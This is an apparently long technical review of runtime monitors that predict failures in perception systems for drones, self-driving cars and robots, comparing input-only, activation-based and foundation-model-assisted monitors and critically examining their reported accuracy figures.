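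| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Depth error (metres) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The images are already in order, with the most reliable first. The errors add up to 10 metres, so the mean error over all ten images is 1.00 metre. If the system discards I and J, the other eight errors add up to 4 metres and the mean falls to 0.50. Continuing in this way gives the curve, which the researchers compare with a perfect monitor, which always discards the worst images first, and with random discarding, which on average changes nothing:

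| Share of images kept | This monitor | Perfect monitor | Random discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

When the system keeps 80% of its images, this monitor does as well as a perfect one. At 50%, the error is nearly twice what it would be with a perfect monitor, because this one gave image E a low score even though the error on that image was 1.5 metres. To remove E, the system has to discard six of its ten images, which is too many for a drone in flight to discard.

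The curve is useful for comparing monitors, but it averages over good and bad images, so it does not show the conditional miss rate. Calculating that rate requires a definition of failure and an alarm threshold. If failure means an error above 1 metre and the alarm threshold is 0.5, the monitor catches I and J but misses E, a conditional miss rate of one in three. It also raises false alarms on G and H, two of the seven good images.

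### What the drone tests showed

Daftry and colleagues compared their monitor with the component's own uncertainty, measured as the average variance of its depth estimates across the image. The monitor gave the better curve for the drone's depth method, a neural network and a regression method. The regression method was the least reliable, and its uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying the images it handled badly.

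They conclude that raw sensor data predicts failures better than a model's uncertainty does. This is too general, since ALERT often did worse than the component's own confidence. Their results support the narrower claim that an unreliable component may also have an unreliable confidence measure, in which case a separate monitor is more useful.

In flight tests of the monitor, the drone flew at 1.5 metres per second through areas with about one tree per 36 square metres or one per 144, and a pilot took over whenever a crash seemed inevitable. With the monitor, the drone averaged more than 1,000 metres, or about 11 minutes, between interventions. This was significantly further than without the monitor, and the difference was larger where the trees were denser.

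When the monitor's score rose above 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and moved sideways, up or down for three seconds at a time, without rotating, until the score improved. The researchers designed these manoeuvres by hand for two known weaknesses of their depth method, sudden rotation and badly exposed images. The flight test therefore measured the combined effect of the monitor and the manoeuvres. A single moving camera needs sideways or vertical motion to judge depth, so some of the gain might have come from the manoeuvres themselves, regardless of when the monitor triggered them. A comparison flight with the same manoeuvres at random times would have separated the two effects.

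The alarms in flight mostly made sense, coming during overexposure, during fast rotation and over open ground, which was not in the training data. But the drone carried no reference sensor on these flights, so the researchers could not count the failures the monitor missed. The drone was also on a light tether, which they say was there only to satisfy federal regulations. All the experiments took place in dense forest, so the monitor may not work over a city.

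### Predicting disengagements on the road

A group at the Technical University of Munich and BMW applied the same approach to whole self-driving cars. Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), used disengagements as failure labels. A disengagement occurs when control passes from the self-driving system to the human. The car triggers some disengagements automatically, for example when it gets too close to another vehicle, and the safety driver triggers others by taking over.

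BMW's development cars recorded 2,549 disengagements in six months of test drives around Munich, on city streets and highways and in all kinds of weather. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each one and added the same number of ten-second excerpts from uneventful driving. These excerpts make up the 14 hours of driving data that the group reports. Disengagements were much rarer in the actual driving than in this dataset, which has one for every 20 seconds.

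The thesis describes three monitors, each of which makes a new prediction ten times a second from the last three seconds of data:

- The camera monitor subtracts images taken one second apart, so that moving objects stand out and the unchanging background disappears. It stacks three of these difference images into one picture and passes it to ResNet50, a standard image classifier.
- The motion monitor reads the car's speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turning.
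- The path monitor reads the routes that the car's planner proposes, which tend to change more from moment to moment before a disengagement.

Only the camera monitor works purely from sensor input. The car's motion partly reflects the self-driving system's decisions, and the planned path is the system's output. Kuhn combined the monitors by late fusion, which here means training each one separately and averaging their failure probabilities. The combined test used a slightly larger set of 2,624 disengagements:

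| What the monitor reads | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned path | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| Camera and motion | 88.2% | 0.953 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

The combination of all three caught over 86% of disengagements seven seconds in advance, with a false alarm rate below 15%. The group's journal paper, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), combines only camera and motion and reports an accuracy above 85% at seven seconds, with a false alarm rate of 20%.

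Kuhn also tried two methods that need no failure labels. One trained a separate network to steer and treated disagreement with the car's own steering as a sign of failure. Its AUROC was only 0.58, although its inventors had reported 90% accuracy in predicting a Tesla's disengagements. The other used disagreement among five copies of the steering network and reached 0.64. On this data, a separately trained second model was of little use unless it learned from recorded failures.

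One weakness of the high accuracies is that half of the test excerpts ended in a disengagement, a far larger share than in normal driving. If a car had one disengagement an hour, that hour would contain 359 other ten-second stretches, and a false alarm rate of 15% per stretch would produce about 54 false alarms for each disengagement.

Kuhn also drew the uneventful excerpts at random, so they differ from the failures in ways that have little to do with the system's weaknesses. On average, the cars drove much faster in the uneventful excerpts, and they began braking about six seconds before a disengagement. The motion monitor seems to have relied on these differences, because its mistakes were typically slow stretches without a disengagement and fast stretches with one. The journal paper describes the camera monitor as detecting generally challenging situations, such as crowded intersections.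 A monitor could therefore score well by recognising busy junctions, without learning which ones this particular system fails at. Comparing each disengagement with an uneventful pass through the same junction would test this.

### What an intervention label measures

Intervention labels take almost no extra effort to collect, because test cars already carry safety drivers. They also cover failures anywhere in the system, including failures that no single component's error measure would show. But they record when a person or the car ended automated driving, which is not quite the same as when the system failed.

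When failure labels come from safety-driver takeovers, they depend on the driver's judgement. A nervous driver may take over where the car would have coped, and Kuhn accepts that not every disengagement would otherwise have led to a crash. A driver may also overlook a failure. For example, if the car fails to detect a cyclist who happens to turn away in time, the driver may notice nothing wrong, and the moment is recorded as a success. A monitor trained on these labels learns to predict what worries drivers, so it may predict failures best when the problem is easy to see through a windscreen.

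An automatic disengagement means the car's existing safety checks have already caught the problem. Predicting one gives the driver more time but doesn't catch a failure that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The driver's own interventions matter more for safety because the car would have kept going without them.

Kuhn's results pool both kinds of disengagement, and the thesis leaves separating them to future work, so the 86% may not hold for each kind. If the two were equally common, a monitor could reach that figure by catching 98% of the automatic disengagements and only 74% of the driver's.

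### What input-only monitors gain and lose

A monitor that reads only the sensor input needs no access to the component, so a company can build one for a detector it has bought and can't inspect. The monitor can also run before the component. Zhang and colleagues point out that this saves computing time, because the system can reject a bad image without running the component on it.

The other advantage is early warning, since fog or a crowded junction is often visible before it causes an error. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) require a warning to come early enough to cover the reaction time, the braking time and a safety margin. A warning more than a few seconds earlier than that counts as too early.

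A car needs at least 4.8 seconds of warning to stop from 50 km/h, which includes 1.5 seconds to react, 2.3 seconds to brake and a margin of 1 second. A seven-second warning is therefore early enough for the car to stop by itself, but it may be too late to hand control to a human driver. Kuhn cites a simulator study in which inattentive drivers took up to 40 seconds to regain full control.

Unlike the older drone and car monitors, a general vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can be asked whether a scene looks dangerous without first being trained on failure labels. Farooq and colleagues tested three such models on 34,912 frames from mobile robots, with labels based mainly on the distance to the nearest person or obstacle. The models classified each frame as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best accuracy was 73.4%, while always answering "safe" would have scored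 71.6%. Across all 96 combinations of model and input, including those with added motion and lidar data, the models recognised at most 1.06% of the unsafe frames.

This is less bad than it sounds, because a model that labels an unsafe frame "potentially unsafe" has still given a warning. The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and were not trained on the task, so larger ones may do better. But even a model that detects danger accurately would not replace a failure predictor, since the component can handle a dangerous scene correctly.

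The main disadvantage of reading only the input is that the monitor has no information about what the component did. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in one foggy image but misses one in another that looks much the same. An input-only monitor will give both images about the same score, because it has learned how often the detector fails in such fog. To distinguish them, it would have to predict what the detector would do with each image.

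Failure is sometimes much easier to predict from the component's intermediate results than from the sensor input alone. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) gives the example of a robot that finds its position by tracking distinctive points in the image. When the camera faces a blank wall, the program finds few points, so a monitor can detect the problem by counting them. An input-only monitor has to learn from labelled examples that blank walls cause problems.

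Kuhn measured a similar effect with a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. In a preliminary test, a monitor that reused the network's early layers had a 4.8% higher AUROC than one that learned its own features from the image. Kuhn also found in the thesis that monitors trained on past failures did worse on rare kinds of object than methods based on the component's output, because the training data contained too few examples of these objects.

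A monitor that uses only the sensor input still depends on the component it monitors, because its failure labels describe one version of that component. If the developers retrain the detector and it gets better in fog, the old monitor will keep raising alarms in fog, and it won't have been trained to predict any new mistakes. The developers then have to collect new failure labels and retrain the monitor.

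## Predicting failure from the monitored network's activations

A monitor needs some record of how the detector processed each image, such as the detector's activations, to tell apart two similar foggy images when the detector gets only one of them right.

### What activations contain

An object detector usually begins with a backbone, a network that turns the image into features, and ends with a head that turns the features into boxes. Each backbone layer applies a set of learned filters, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place in the image. Early layers have fine grids and tend to respond to edges and textures, while later layers have coarser grids and respond to larger patterns, such as a wheel or a person's outline.

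When a detector misses a pedestrian in fog, it returns the same empty list of detections as it would for an empty road, but its activations may differ. Some filters may have responded at the pedestrian's position, but too weakly for the detection head to produce a box. The fog also changes the activations, for example by weakening the response to edges across the whole image. A monitor trained on failure labels can learn that either pattern often goes with a miss.

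### One pipeline, step by step

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, built a simple version for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. For each frame, it works as follows:

1. The detector processes the image as usual, and the monitor copies the activations of the last backbone layer.
2. The monitor reduces each channel to its mean, its maximum and its standard deviation. This step is called pooling. The ResNet-50 backbone has 2,048 channels in its last layer, so the result is a list of 6,144 numbers.
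3. A small classifier turns the list into a probability that the detector has failed on this frame.
4. If the probability is above the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The mean, maximum and standard deviation together preserve more information than the mean alone. Suppose a channel has 16 cells. In one frame, a single cell has the value 8 and the others are 0. In another, every cell is 0.5. The mean is 0.5 in both frames, but the maximum is 8 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and the standard deviation is 1.9 in the first and 0 in the second. None of the three statistics records where in the image the response occurred, so the monitor can't distinguish a response on the road ahead from one on the pavement.

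Rahman and colleagues labeled a frame as a failure if the detector's mean average precision (mAP) on that frame fell below a chosen threshold. mAP is the standard score for detectors. For one class of object, average precision combines how many objects the detector found with how many of its boxes were wrong, and mAP is the average over classes. The labeled frames were held out from the detector's training.

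They tested the monitor on KITTI and on BDD, a larger and more varied collection of driving videos from the United States. These are the AUROCs for detectors with a small backbone (ResNet-18) and a larger one (ResNet-50):

| Score | KITTI, small | KITTI, larger | BDD, small | BDD, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor using the detector's activations | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.820 | 0.795 |
| Detector's mean confidence | 0.320 | 0.358 | 0.653 | 0.665 |
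| Number of boxes | 0.128 | 0.110 | 0.368 | 0.363 |

On KITTI, the number of boxes predicts failure about as well as the activations do, although its raw AUROCs make it look much worse. They are far below 0.5, which means the score is informative in reverse, and reversing it gives 0.872 and 0.890. So on KITTI the monitor may have learned little more than how many objects were in view. On BDD the reversed count reaches only about 0.63, so the activations did add something there.

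At the threshold that Rahman and colleagues used, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.902 still missed 41% of the failed frames.

### From one layer to several

A network that predicts failure from another network's activations is sometimes called an observer network. *FSNet* (2021) attached one to a network that labels every pixel of an image and trained the two together. The observer outputs a map of the pixels likely to be mislabeled, rather than one prediction for the whole image.

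Rahman's group extended their method to short clips because a detector's mAP can jump between two nearly identical frames. In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020), the monitor uses activations from all the backbone's layers over ten frames to predict which of five bands the clip's mAP falls in. The detector and monitor were trained on different datasets and tested on a third. The monitor detected clips with an mAP below 0.4 with an AUROC of 0.860 to 0.929, compared with 0.560 to 0.746 for a monitor that used only the last layer.

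The figures reported for one test are inconsistent, because catching 95% of failures with a false alarm rate of 6.4% requires an AUROC of at least 0.889, but the paper gives 0.873. The two monitors used different layers and also handled position differently, since the last-layer monitor removed all position information by averaging. The monitor took 3.3 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 28 for the detector.

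The monitor in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues at the University of Warwick, 2024) keeps the positions of the activations by passing the last layer's complete activation grids to a small image classifier. Because raw activations might reduce the classifier's accuracy, the researchers first set the weakest 75% or 90% of the values to zero. For a detector called FCOS, this pruning reduced the conditional miss rate on BDD from 24% to 11% but increased it on KITTI from 37% to 49%. The AUROC rose slightly on both, so the miss rates partly reflect the threshold used. Pruning alone took 75 milliseconds per image, more than twice the time between frames at 30 frames per second.

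The same study also tests monitors under dataset shift, training them on one dataset and running them on the other. For FCOS and Faster R-CNN, the monitors that used complete grids had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.64, and most of them made the same prediction for nearly every frame. One that was trained on BDD without pruning missed 99.9% of the failures on KITTI. Monitors that used pooled statistics did slightly better, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.66. These results are from 2024, but they suggest that a monitor tested only on the dataset it was trained on may perform poorly on another.

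Yatbaz and colleagues also found that the monitor's performance depends heavily on how failure is defined. For the detector YOLOv8 on KITTI, raising the mAP threshold that defines failure from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered the monitor's AUROC from 0.950 to 0.638. A frame can also count as a success under mAP despite a dangerous miss. In one street scene, the detector missed a cyclist but found enough of the other objects for the frame to pass the threshold.

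For this reason the group changed the label when it moved to lidar detectors, which find objects in a cloud of laser reflections. *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) labels a frame a failure if the detector misses any object. A companion paper, *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024), counts only missed objects inside an ellipse that reaches 30 metres ahead of the car, 20 metres behind it and 10 metres to each side.

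The companion paper also tested whether to delete everything outside the ellipse before computing the monitor's activations. This lowered the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.738 on KITTI but raised it from 0.770 to 0.809 on NuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. The researchers chose the ellipse size that gave the best monitoring results, but stopping distance would be a better guide. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared from 80 km/h needs 41 metres to stop, so this monitor learns to ignore some objects that the car could hit.

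### LFA: weighting the layers

In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) work with camera images and let the monitor learn which layers to use. The monitor averages each channel over the image, which gives one list of numbers for each of the four stages of a ResNet-50 backbone. It converts the lists to the same length and passes them to a small transformer, whose attention mechanism combines them using weights that can change from frame to frame. A classifier turns the result into a failure probability.

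A frame is erroneous if the detector misses at least one annotated vehicle or person. An object counts as found if the detector predicts a box of the right class whose overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The researchers trained the monitor on images held out from the detector's training and tested it on a third set. The detectors were Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR.

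They compared LFA with the Warwick group's last-layer monitors, with and without pruning, and with a method they call SF. They describe SF as using the detector's confidence scores, but they cite Rahman's per-frame study, whose monitor used pooled activations. It is unclear which of these two methods they tested.

| Dataset and detector | LFA: AUROC | Last layer: AUROC | SF: AUROC | LFA: miss rate | Last layer: miss rate |
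|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.912 | 0.891 | 0.854 | 21% | 6% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.842 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 20% | 20% |
| BDD, DETR | 0.805 | 0.774 | 0.798 | 13% | 33% |
| BDD, Faster R-CNN | 0.716 | 0.697 | 0.701 | 3% | 4% |

The last-layer figures are for the version without pruning. LFA has the highest AUROC in every row, though on BDD its lead over the next best method is at most 0.015. The miss rates are harder to interpret because the paper does not give the corresponding false alarm rates. For example, the 3% miss rate in the bottom row comes with an AUROC of 0.716, so the monitor must also raise an alarm on at least 26% of the frames that the detector handled correctly.

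About half of the gain on KITTI with Faster R-CNN came from using more layers. The last layer alone reached 0.793, a version that averaged the four lists with equal weights reached 0.820, and the full method reached 0.842.

Keser and Knoll show two false alarms on frames where the annotators had left out an object, and suggest that LFA can detect such omissions. But the detector had found both objects, so a vehicle would have had no reason to react to the alarms.

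LFA has 1.8 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the monitors that read complete grids. The paper reports run times below a millisecond for all the methods, but the Warwick study it cites measured 3 milliseconds on a graphics processor for a complete-grid monitor, excluding pruning. The paper does not test the methods under dataset shift, the condition in which the earlier last-layer monitors failed.

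### TRIM: adding time

The Warwick group, now at Queen's University Belfast, followed up with *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), which uses activations from the last few frames as well as the current one. Occlusion often builds up gradually, as when a parked van hides more and more of a pedestrian, so the group tested whether changes in the activations help to predict misses.

TRIM monitors CenterPoint, a lidar detector, without retraining it. It reads activations from two blocks of the backbone and, in some versions, the neck that follows them. For each channel, it computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network then processes these statistics from four frames, which span 1.5 seconds.

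The error label is closer to what matters for braking than the one used in the earlier lidar work. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. A road user counts as found if the detector places an object of the same class within 3 metres of it. The researchers trained and tuned the monitor on 700 NuScenes drives and tested it on another 150, which contained 6,019 frames, including 918 errors.

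| Method | AUROC | False alarm rate when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence score | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance from error-free training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| TRIM, current frame only | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Adding temporal information helped, but the monitor is still far from usable on its own. To catch about 870 of the 918 errors, it would raise false alarms on roughly 3,870 of the 5,101 correct frames. The researchers describe TRIM as a lightweight supplementary signal. The 0.018 gain in AUROC is also less certain than the small variation across three training runs of each version suggests. That variation reflects only the randomness of training, and a different set of 150 drives could change the figures by more.

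The AUROC of 0.704 is not comparable with the 0.933 that the group reported in 2024 for the same detector, also on NuScenes, because the older label counted a miss anywhere around the car and required a closer match between boxes. Such a miss is very likely at a busy junction, so a monitor could probably score well on the older label by recognising busy scenes.

TRIM can also predict errors slightly ahead of time. A version that used all three sets of activations had an AUROC of 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead. Yatbaz and colleagues caution that persistent errors may explain part of this predictive performance. If the detector is already missing a cyclist, it will often still be missing them half a second later, and predicting that gives no extra warning.

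The final network takes 0.16 milliseconds on a CPU, and computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a GPU. TRIM was trained and tested only on NuScenes, so, like LFA, it has not been tested under dataset shift.

### What the monitor cannot recover

All of these monitors have their own weights, and some learned from different images than the detector did, but they get information about the scene only through the detector's features. The detector computes activations φ(x) from an image x at the layer the monitor reads. The detector's output is h(φ(x)), where h is the rest of the detector, and the monitor's score is g(φ(x)), where g is the monitor.

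If the detector's activations φ are the same for a street with a pedestrian and for the same street without one, the detector gives the same output for both, and so does the monitor, whatever its weights. Training the monitor on separate data can't help, because its input is identical for both streets even though one is labeled a failure and the other a success. The best it can do is give both an intermediate score.

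In practice, different inputs rarely produce identical activations, so usually only some of the information about the input is lost. The monitor can also use the surroundings, since features that no longer represent a pedestrian may still represent the fog. Failures are therefore hardest to predict without such a cue, for example when the early layers treat an unusual vehicle as background on a clear day.

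If this argument matters in practice, monitors should do better when they read earlier layers, before the detector has discarded as much. The 2024 lidar study by Yatbaz and colleagues tested this directly:

| What the monitor reads | AUROC: PointPillars on KITTI | AUROC: CenterPoint on NuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Point cloud after initial processing | 0.842 | 0.920 |
| Middle of the backbone | 0.837 | 0.933 |
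| End of the backbone | 0.804 | 0.892 |
| All three | 0.831 | 0.929 |

The earlier layers did better on both datasets but took more computing time. Reading the processed point cloud took 11.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 2 for the other versions. TRIM also did better with layers before the neck. Its AUROC was 0.661 with the first backbone block, 0.694 with the second and 0.637 with the neck.

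This fits the idea that detectors discard useful information, but other results don't. CenterPoint computes its second block from its first, so the second can't contain anything about the scene that the first lacks, yet TRIM did better with the second. Adding the neck to the two blocks lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692, although extra input can't remove information. So the scores also depend on how easily a small monitor can learn from each layer, and on what pooling discards. The early layers of a lidar detector have finer grids, which may be enough to explain their advantage.

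For cameras, the evidence for early layers is weaker. With Faster R-CNN, LFA put half of its attention weight on the second of the four stages on KITTI and two thirds on the third stage on BDD, with almost none on the first stage for either dataset. These weights only show which layers the trained monitor relied on, and a different monitor might have extracted more information from the first stage.

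A more direct test would start with pedestrians that the detector missed. For each layer, researchers could train a small classifier to tell from the activations whether a pedestrian is present. If the classifier succeeds on an early layer but fails on a later one, the detector discarded the information about the pedestrian between those layers, and a monitor that reads only the later layer is unlikely to detect the miss.

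In one street scene from the Warwick group's camera study, Faster R-CNN missed a pedestrian and a cyclist in poor light, and the monitor classified the frame as free of error. A single example doesn't show how common this is. It also doesn't show whether the features had lost the information about the two people or the monitor had just learned badly.

### The case for reading the component's own features

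The counter-argument is that the detector's activations show how its filters responded to an image. A separate network may identify the image as difficult, but it lacks this information. Errors can also arise after the tapped layer, when the detector's head produces a wrong output from adequate features. A monitor that reads those features has a fair chance of catching such errors.

Rahman's per-frame study offers some support. The researchers compared the detector's own activations with features from two separate networks, one trained to recognise objects in photographs and the other to recognise places. The detector's features had the highest AUROC in all eight tests, four on familiar data and four under dataset shift. For example, in the test with the larger backbone where both the detector and the monitor were trained on KITTI and run on BDD, the detector's features reached 0.825, compared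 with 0.578 for the object network and 0.637 for the place network.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the monitor received three statistics for each of the detector's channels but only the mean for the other networks' channels. When the monitor received only the mean for all three networks, the detector's features performed best in six of the eight tests. The separate networks were also small and had not been trained on driving scenes, so this 2020 result is weak evidence about larger models.

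A network's outputs are sometimes more useful to a monitor than its activations. This was true of the predicted lanes and confidence scores from the lane-mapping network that Advani and colleagues monitored in 2026. It is less likely to be true when an object detector misses a pedestrian, because the detector returns no box for the monitor to use.

The arguments for and against reading the detector's features can both be right because they concern different failures. Reading the features helps the monitor catch errors that leave a trace in them, and a higher AUROC can come entirely from catching more of those errors. To catch a missed pedestrian who left no trace in the features, the monitor needs information that did not pass through the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore combine the detector's activations with the features of a separately trained model.

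## Adding a model trained separately on other data

To catch pedestrians who are missing from the detector's features, a monitor can also use features that a second network, not trained on the detector's data, extracts from the image. Most recent attempts use a foundation model, which is a large network trained on broad data that provides features other developers can reuse.

### What a foundation model offers

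A detector such as YOLOv8 is trained to reproduce the boxes that annotators have drawn on photographs, so it can discard anything in the picture that doesn't help with that. Zimmermann and colleagues pair YOLOv8 with DINO, a foundation model that learned without boxes or class names. DINO was trained to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph, so its features tend to describe the whole scene, including things that no annotator marked. The two networks also differ in architecture, since YOLOv8 is mostly convolutional and DINO is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares them with each other.

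DINO may represent a person whom the detector has missed, because it has a different architecture and was trained on different data with a different objective. It is also easy to adapt, because developers can leave its weights unchanged and train only a small network on top. But DINO's features contain no information about how the detector processed the image, and its training did not cover failures, so developers have to supply both that information and the training on failures.

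### From two sets of features to one angle

Zimmermann and colleagues call their monitor KGFP, short for Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction. It processes each image as follows:

1. YOLOv8 looks for objects as usual, and the monitor copies its features at three scales: a grid of 80 × 80 cells for small objects, 40 × 40 for medium ones and 20 × 20 for large ones. It merges them into one grid and cuts this into patches.
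2. DINO processes the same image and returns one list of 768 numbers for the whole picture.
3. Attention layers mix DINO's list into the detector's patches. There is only one list, so every patch receives the same addition.
4. Two small networks, called encoders, each produce a list of 64 numbers. One encoder reads the mixed detector features and the other reads DINO's list alone.
5. The monitor measures the angle between the two lists and raises an alarm if it is too wide.

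If e_d is the list from the detector side and e_w the list from DINO, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (e_d · e_w) / (‖e_d‖ × ‖e_w‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The score is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With two numbers per list instead of 64, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) score 15/25, or 0.6. KGFP's threshold is 0.843, an angle of about 33 degrees, so it would accept the first pair and raise an alarm on the second.

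An image counts as a failure if YOLOv8 misses at least one annotated person. A person counts as found only if YOLOv8 produces a box with a confidence of at least 0.5 that meets the same overlap rule as in LFA. Training makes the two lists more similar for successes and less similar for failures.

Both encoders learned from the same failure labels, and DINO's features already entered the detector's side in step 3, so the angle does not measure disagreement between two independent models. KGFP is a trained classifier with an unusual last step. Replacing that step with an ordinary classifier lowered the result by 0.8 percentage points on familiar pictures and did not change it on unfamiliar ones.

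They chose to measure the angle between the two lists because random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so a meaningless input should set off the alarm. They also expect the lists to diverge when the image is new to either network. But a trained encoder does not produce random numbers for an unfamiliar image, so only a test can show whether this works.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar pictures

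Zimmermann and colleagues use the monitor as a gate that accepts or rejects each image. Their main measure is person recall, the share of annotated people that YOLOv8 finds in the accepted images. On COCO, person recall rose from 64.3% with no gate to 84.5% with the gate set to a 5% false alarm rate.

The paper does not report how many images the gate rejected, but the two recall figures imply that those images contained at least 24% of the people in the test set. YOLOv8 finds 643 of every 1,000 people overall and 84.5% of the people in accepted images. The accepted images therefore contained at most 761 of every 1,000 people (643 / 0.845), which leaves at least 239 in rejected images. This minimum assumes that YOLOv8 found nobody in the rejected images. If it found half of the people there, those images contained about 59% of everyone in the test set. The rejected images were probably crowded,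 so the share of images rejected would be smaller, but much of the gate's improvement clearly comes from rejecting difficult images. A car that slowed down after each rejection might do so constantly in a busy street.

All 2,693 test images contain at least one person, so the test does not show whether KGFP can distinguish an empty road from one with a missed pedestrian. A vehicle's monitor would have to do this constantly on most roads.

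The researchers then kept the same threshold and tested the gate on six kinds of unfamiliar picture from the COCO-O collection. The last column gives the best of the five other methods they tested.

| Pictures | No gate | KGFP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 15.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 33.4% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
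| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

In the paper's results, YOLOv8 detected 34.2% of the people in the novel pictures that the gate let through, although the recall in its conclusion is about 85% for both familiar and novel pictures. The angle therefore did not reliably widen when the input was new. The monitor still ranked the novel pictures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.929 on COCO.

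Bad weather is the only one of the six conditions that a car would regularly meet. The paper describes the result in bad weather as close to the result on familiar pictures, but YOLOv8 without a gate already did slightly better in bad weather than on COCO. The gate added 5 points in bad weather, compared with 20 on COCO.

KGFP's failure labels also have a weakness. Keser and Knoll took their labels from held-out images, but KGFP's came from COCO's training images, which YOLOv8 had already learned from. The researchers trained KGFP on nine tenths of those training images and set its threshold on the remaining tenth. The 5% false alarm rate therefore applies to images that YOLOv8 had already seen, and the rate on the test images may be different.

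### The more separate monitor was the weaker one

Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a classifier that reads only DINO's list. It had the same failure labels as KGFP but no access to the detector's features. Arranging the tests by what each monitor reads shows how much this cost:

| Monitor | Detector's features | DINO | Trained on failures | Recall, COCO | Recall, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
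| No gate | | | | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Three novelty scores | Yes | No | No | 65.1–65.5% | 67.3–68.3% |
| Novelty score on DINO | No | Yes | No | 65.2% | 66.6% |
| Classifier on DINO | No | Yes | Yes | 69.1% | 65.2% |
| KGFP | Yes | Yes | Yes | 84.5% | 71.4% |

The classifier on DINO achieved only about a quarter of KGFP's gain on COCO. In bad weather, the detector did slightly worse on the images the classifier accepted than on the average image, so using no gate would have been better.

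This result counts against the idea that a monitor improves as it becomes more separate. A likely reason is that the classifier, like any input-only monitor, receives no information about how the detector responded. Another possible reason is that DINO's single list summarises the entire picture and may leave out a small, distant person, while KGFP uses the detector's features on a fine grid. A classifier that used DINO's features patch by patch would be just as separate and might do much better.

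The table also lacks a row for a classifier trained on failures with only the detector's features as input. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that DINO improves failure prediction over the detector's features alone, but the monitors they tested on those features alone were all novelty scores, which were trained only on successes. Most of the 84.5% might come from the detector's features and the failure labels, with DINO adding little.

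Their comparison of foundation models does not settle this. They replaced DINO with three other models, including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions and is about five times as large as DINO. Person recall on COCO stayed between 84.4% and 85.1%. All four models may supply the same useful information, or the monitor may hardly use any of them. Pairing each image with the DINO list of a different image would help distinguish these explanations. If recall among the accepted images barely fell, DINO would be contributing little.

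### What the fused monitor shares with the detector

A monitor that reads only the detector's features cannot use information those features have lost. KGFP removes this limit by adding DINO's features, which may still hold some trace of a pedestrian that the detector's features have lost. But training does not require the monitor to use that trace, because it favours whatever best predicts the failure labels over the whole training set. If the detector's features are enough to predict most failures, the monitor may learn little about the few that leave no trace in them.

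Both networks also receive the same camera image, so fog can hide a pedestrian from both. Their training data are more similar than they look, because COCO and the pictures used to train DINO are mostly photographs that people put online. A scene that people rarely photograph, such as someone lying on an unlit road, is likely to be rare in both datasets.

Even the classifier that reads only DINO features depends on the detector through its failure labels, although the two share no weights, features or architecture. If those labels come from the detector's own training images, both can fail on the same input. Suppose the detector has memorised a half-hidden cyclist in one of those images. The label records a success, so the monitor learns to predict success for such cyclists. When the detector misses a similar cyclist on a new street, the monitor raises no alarm.

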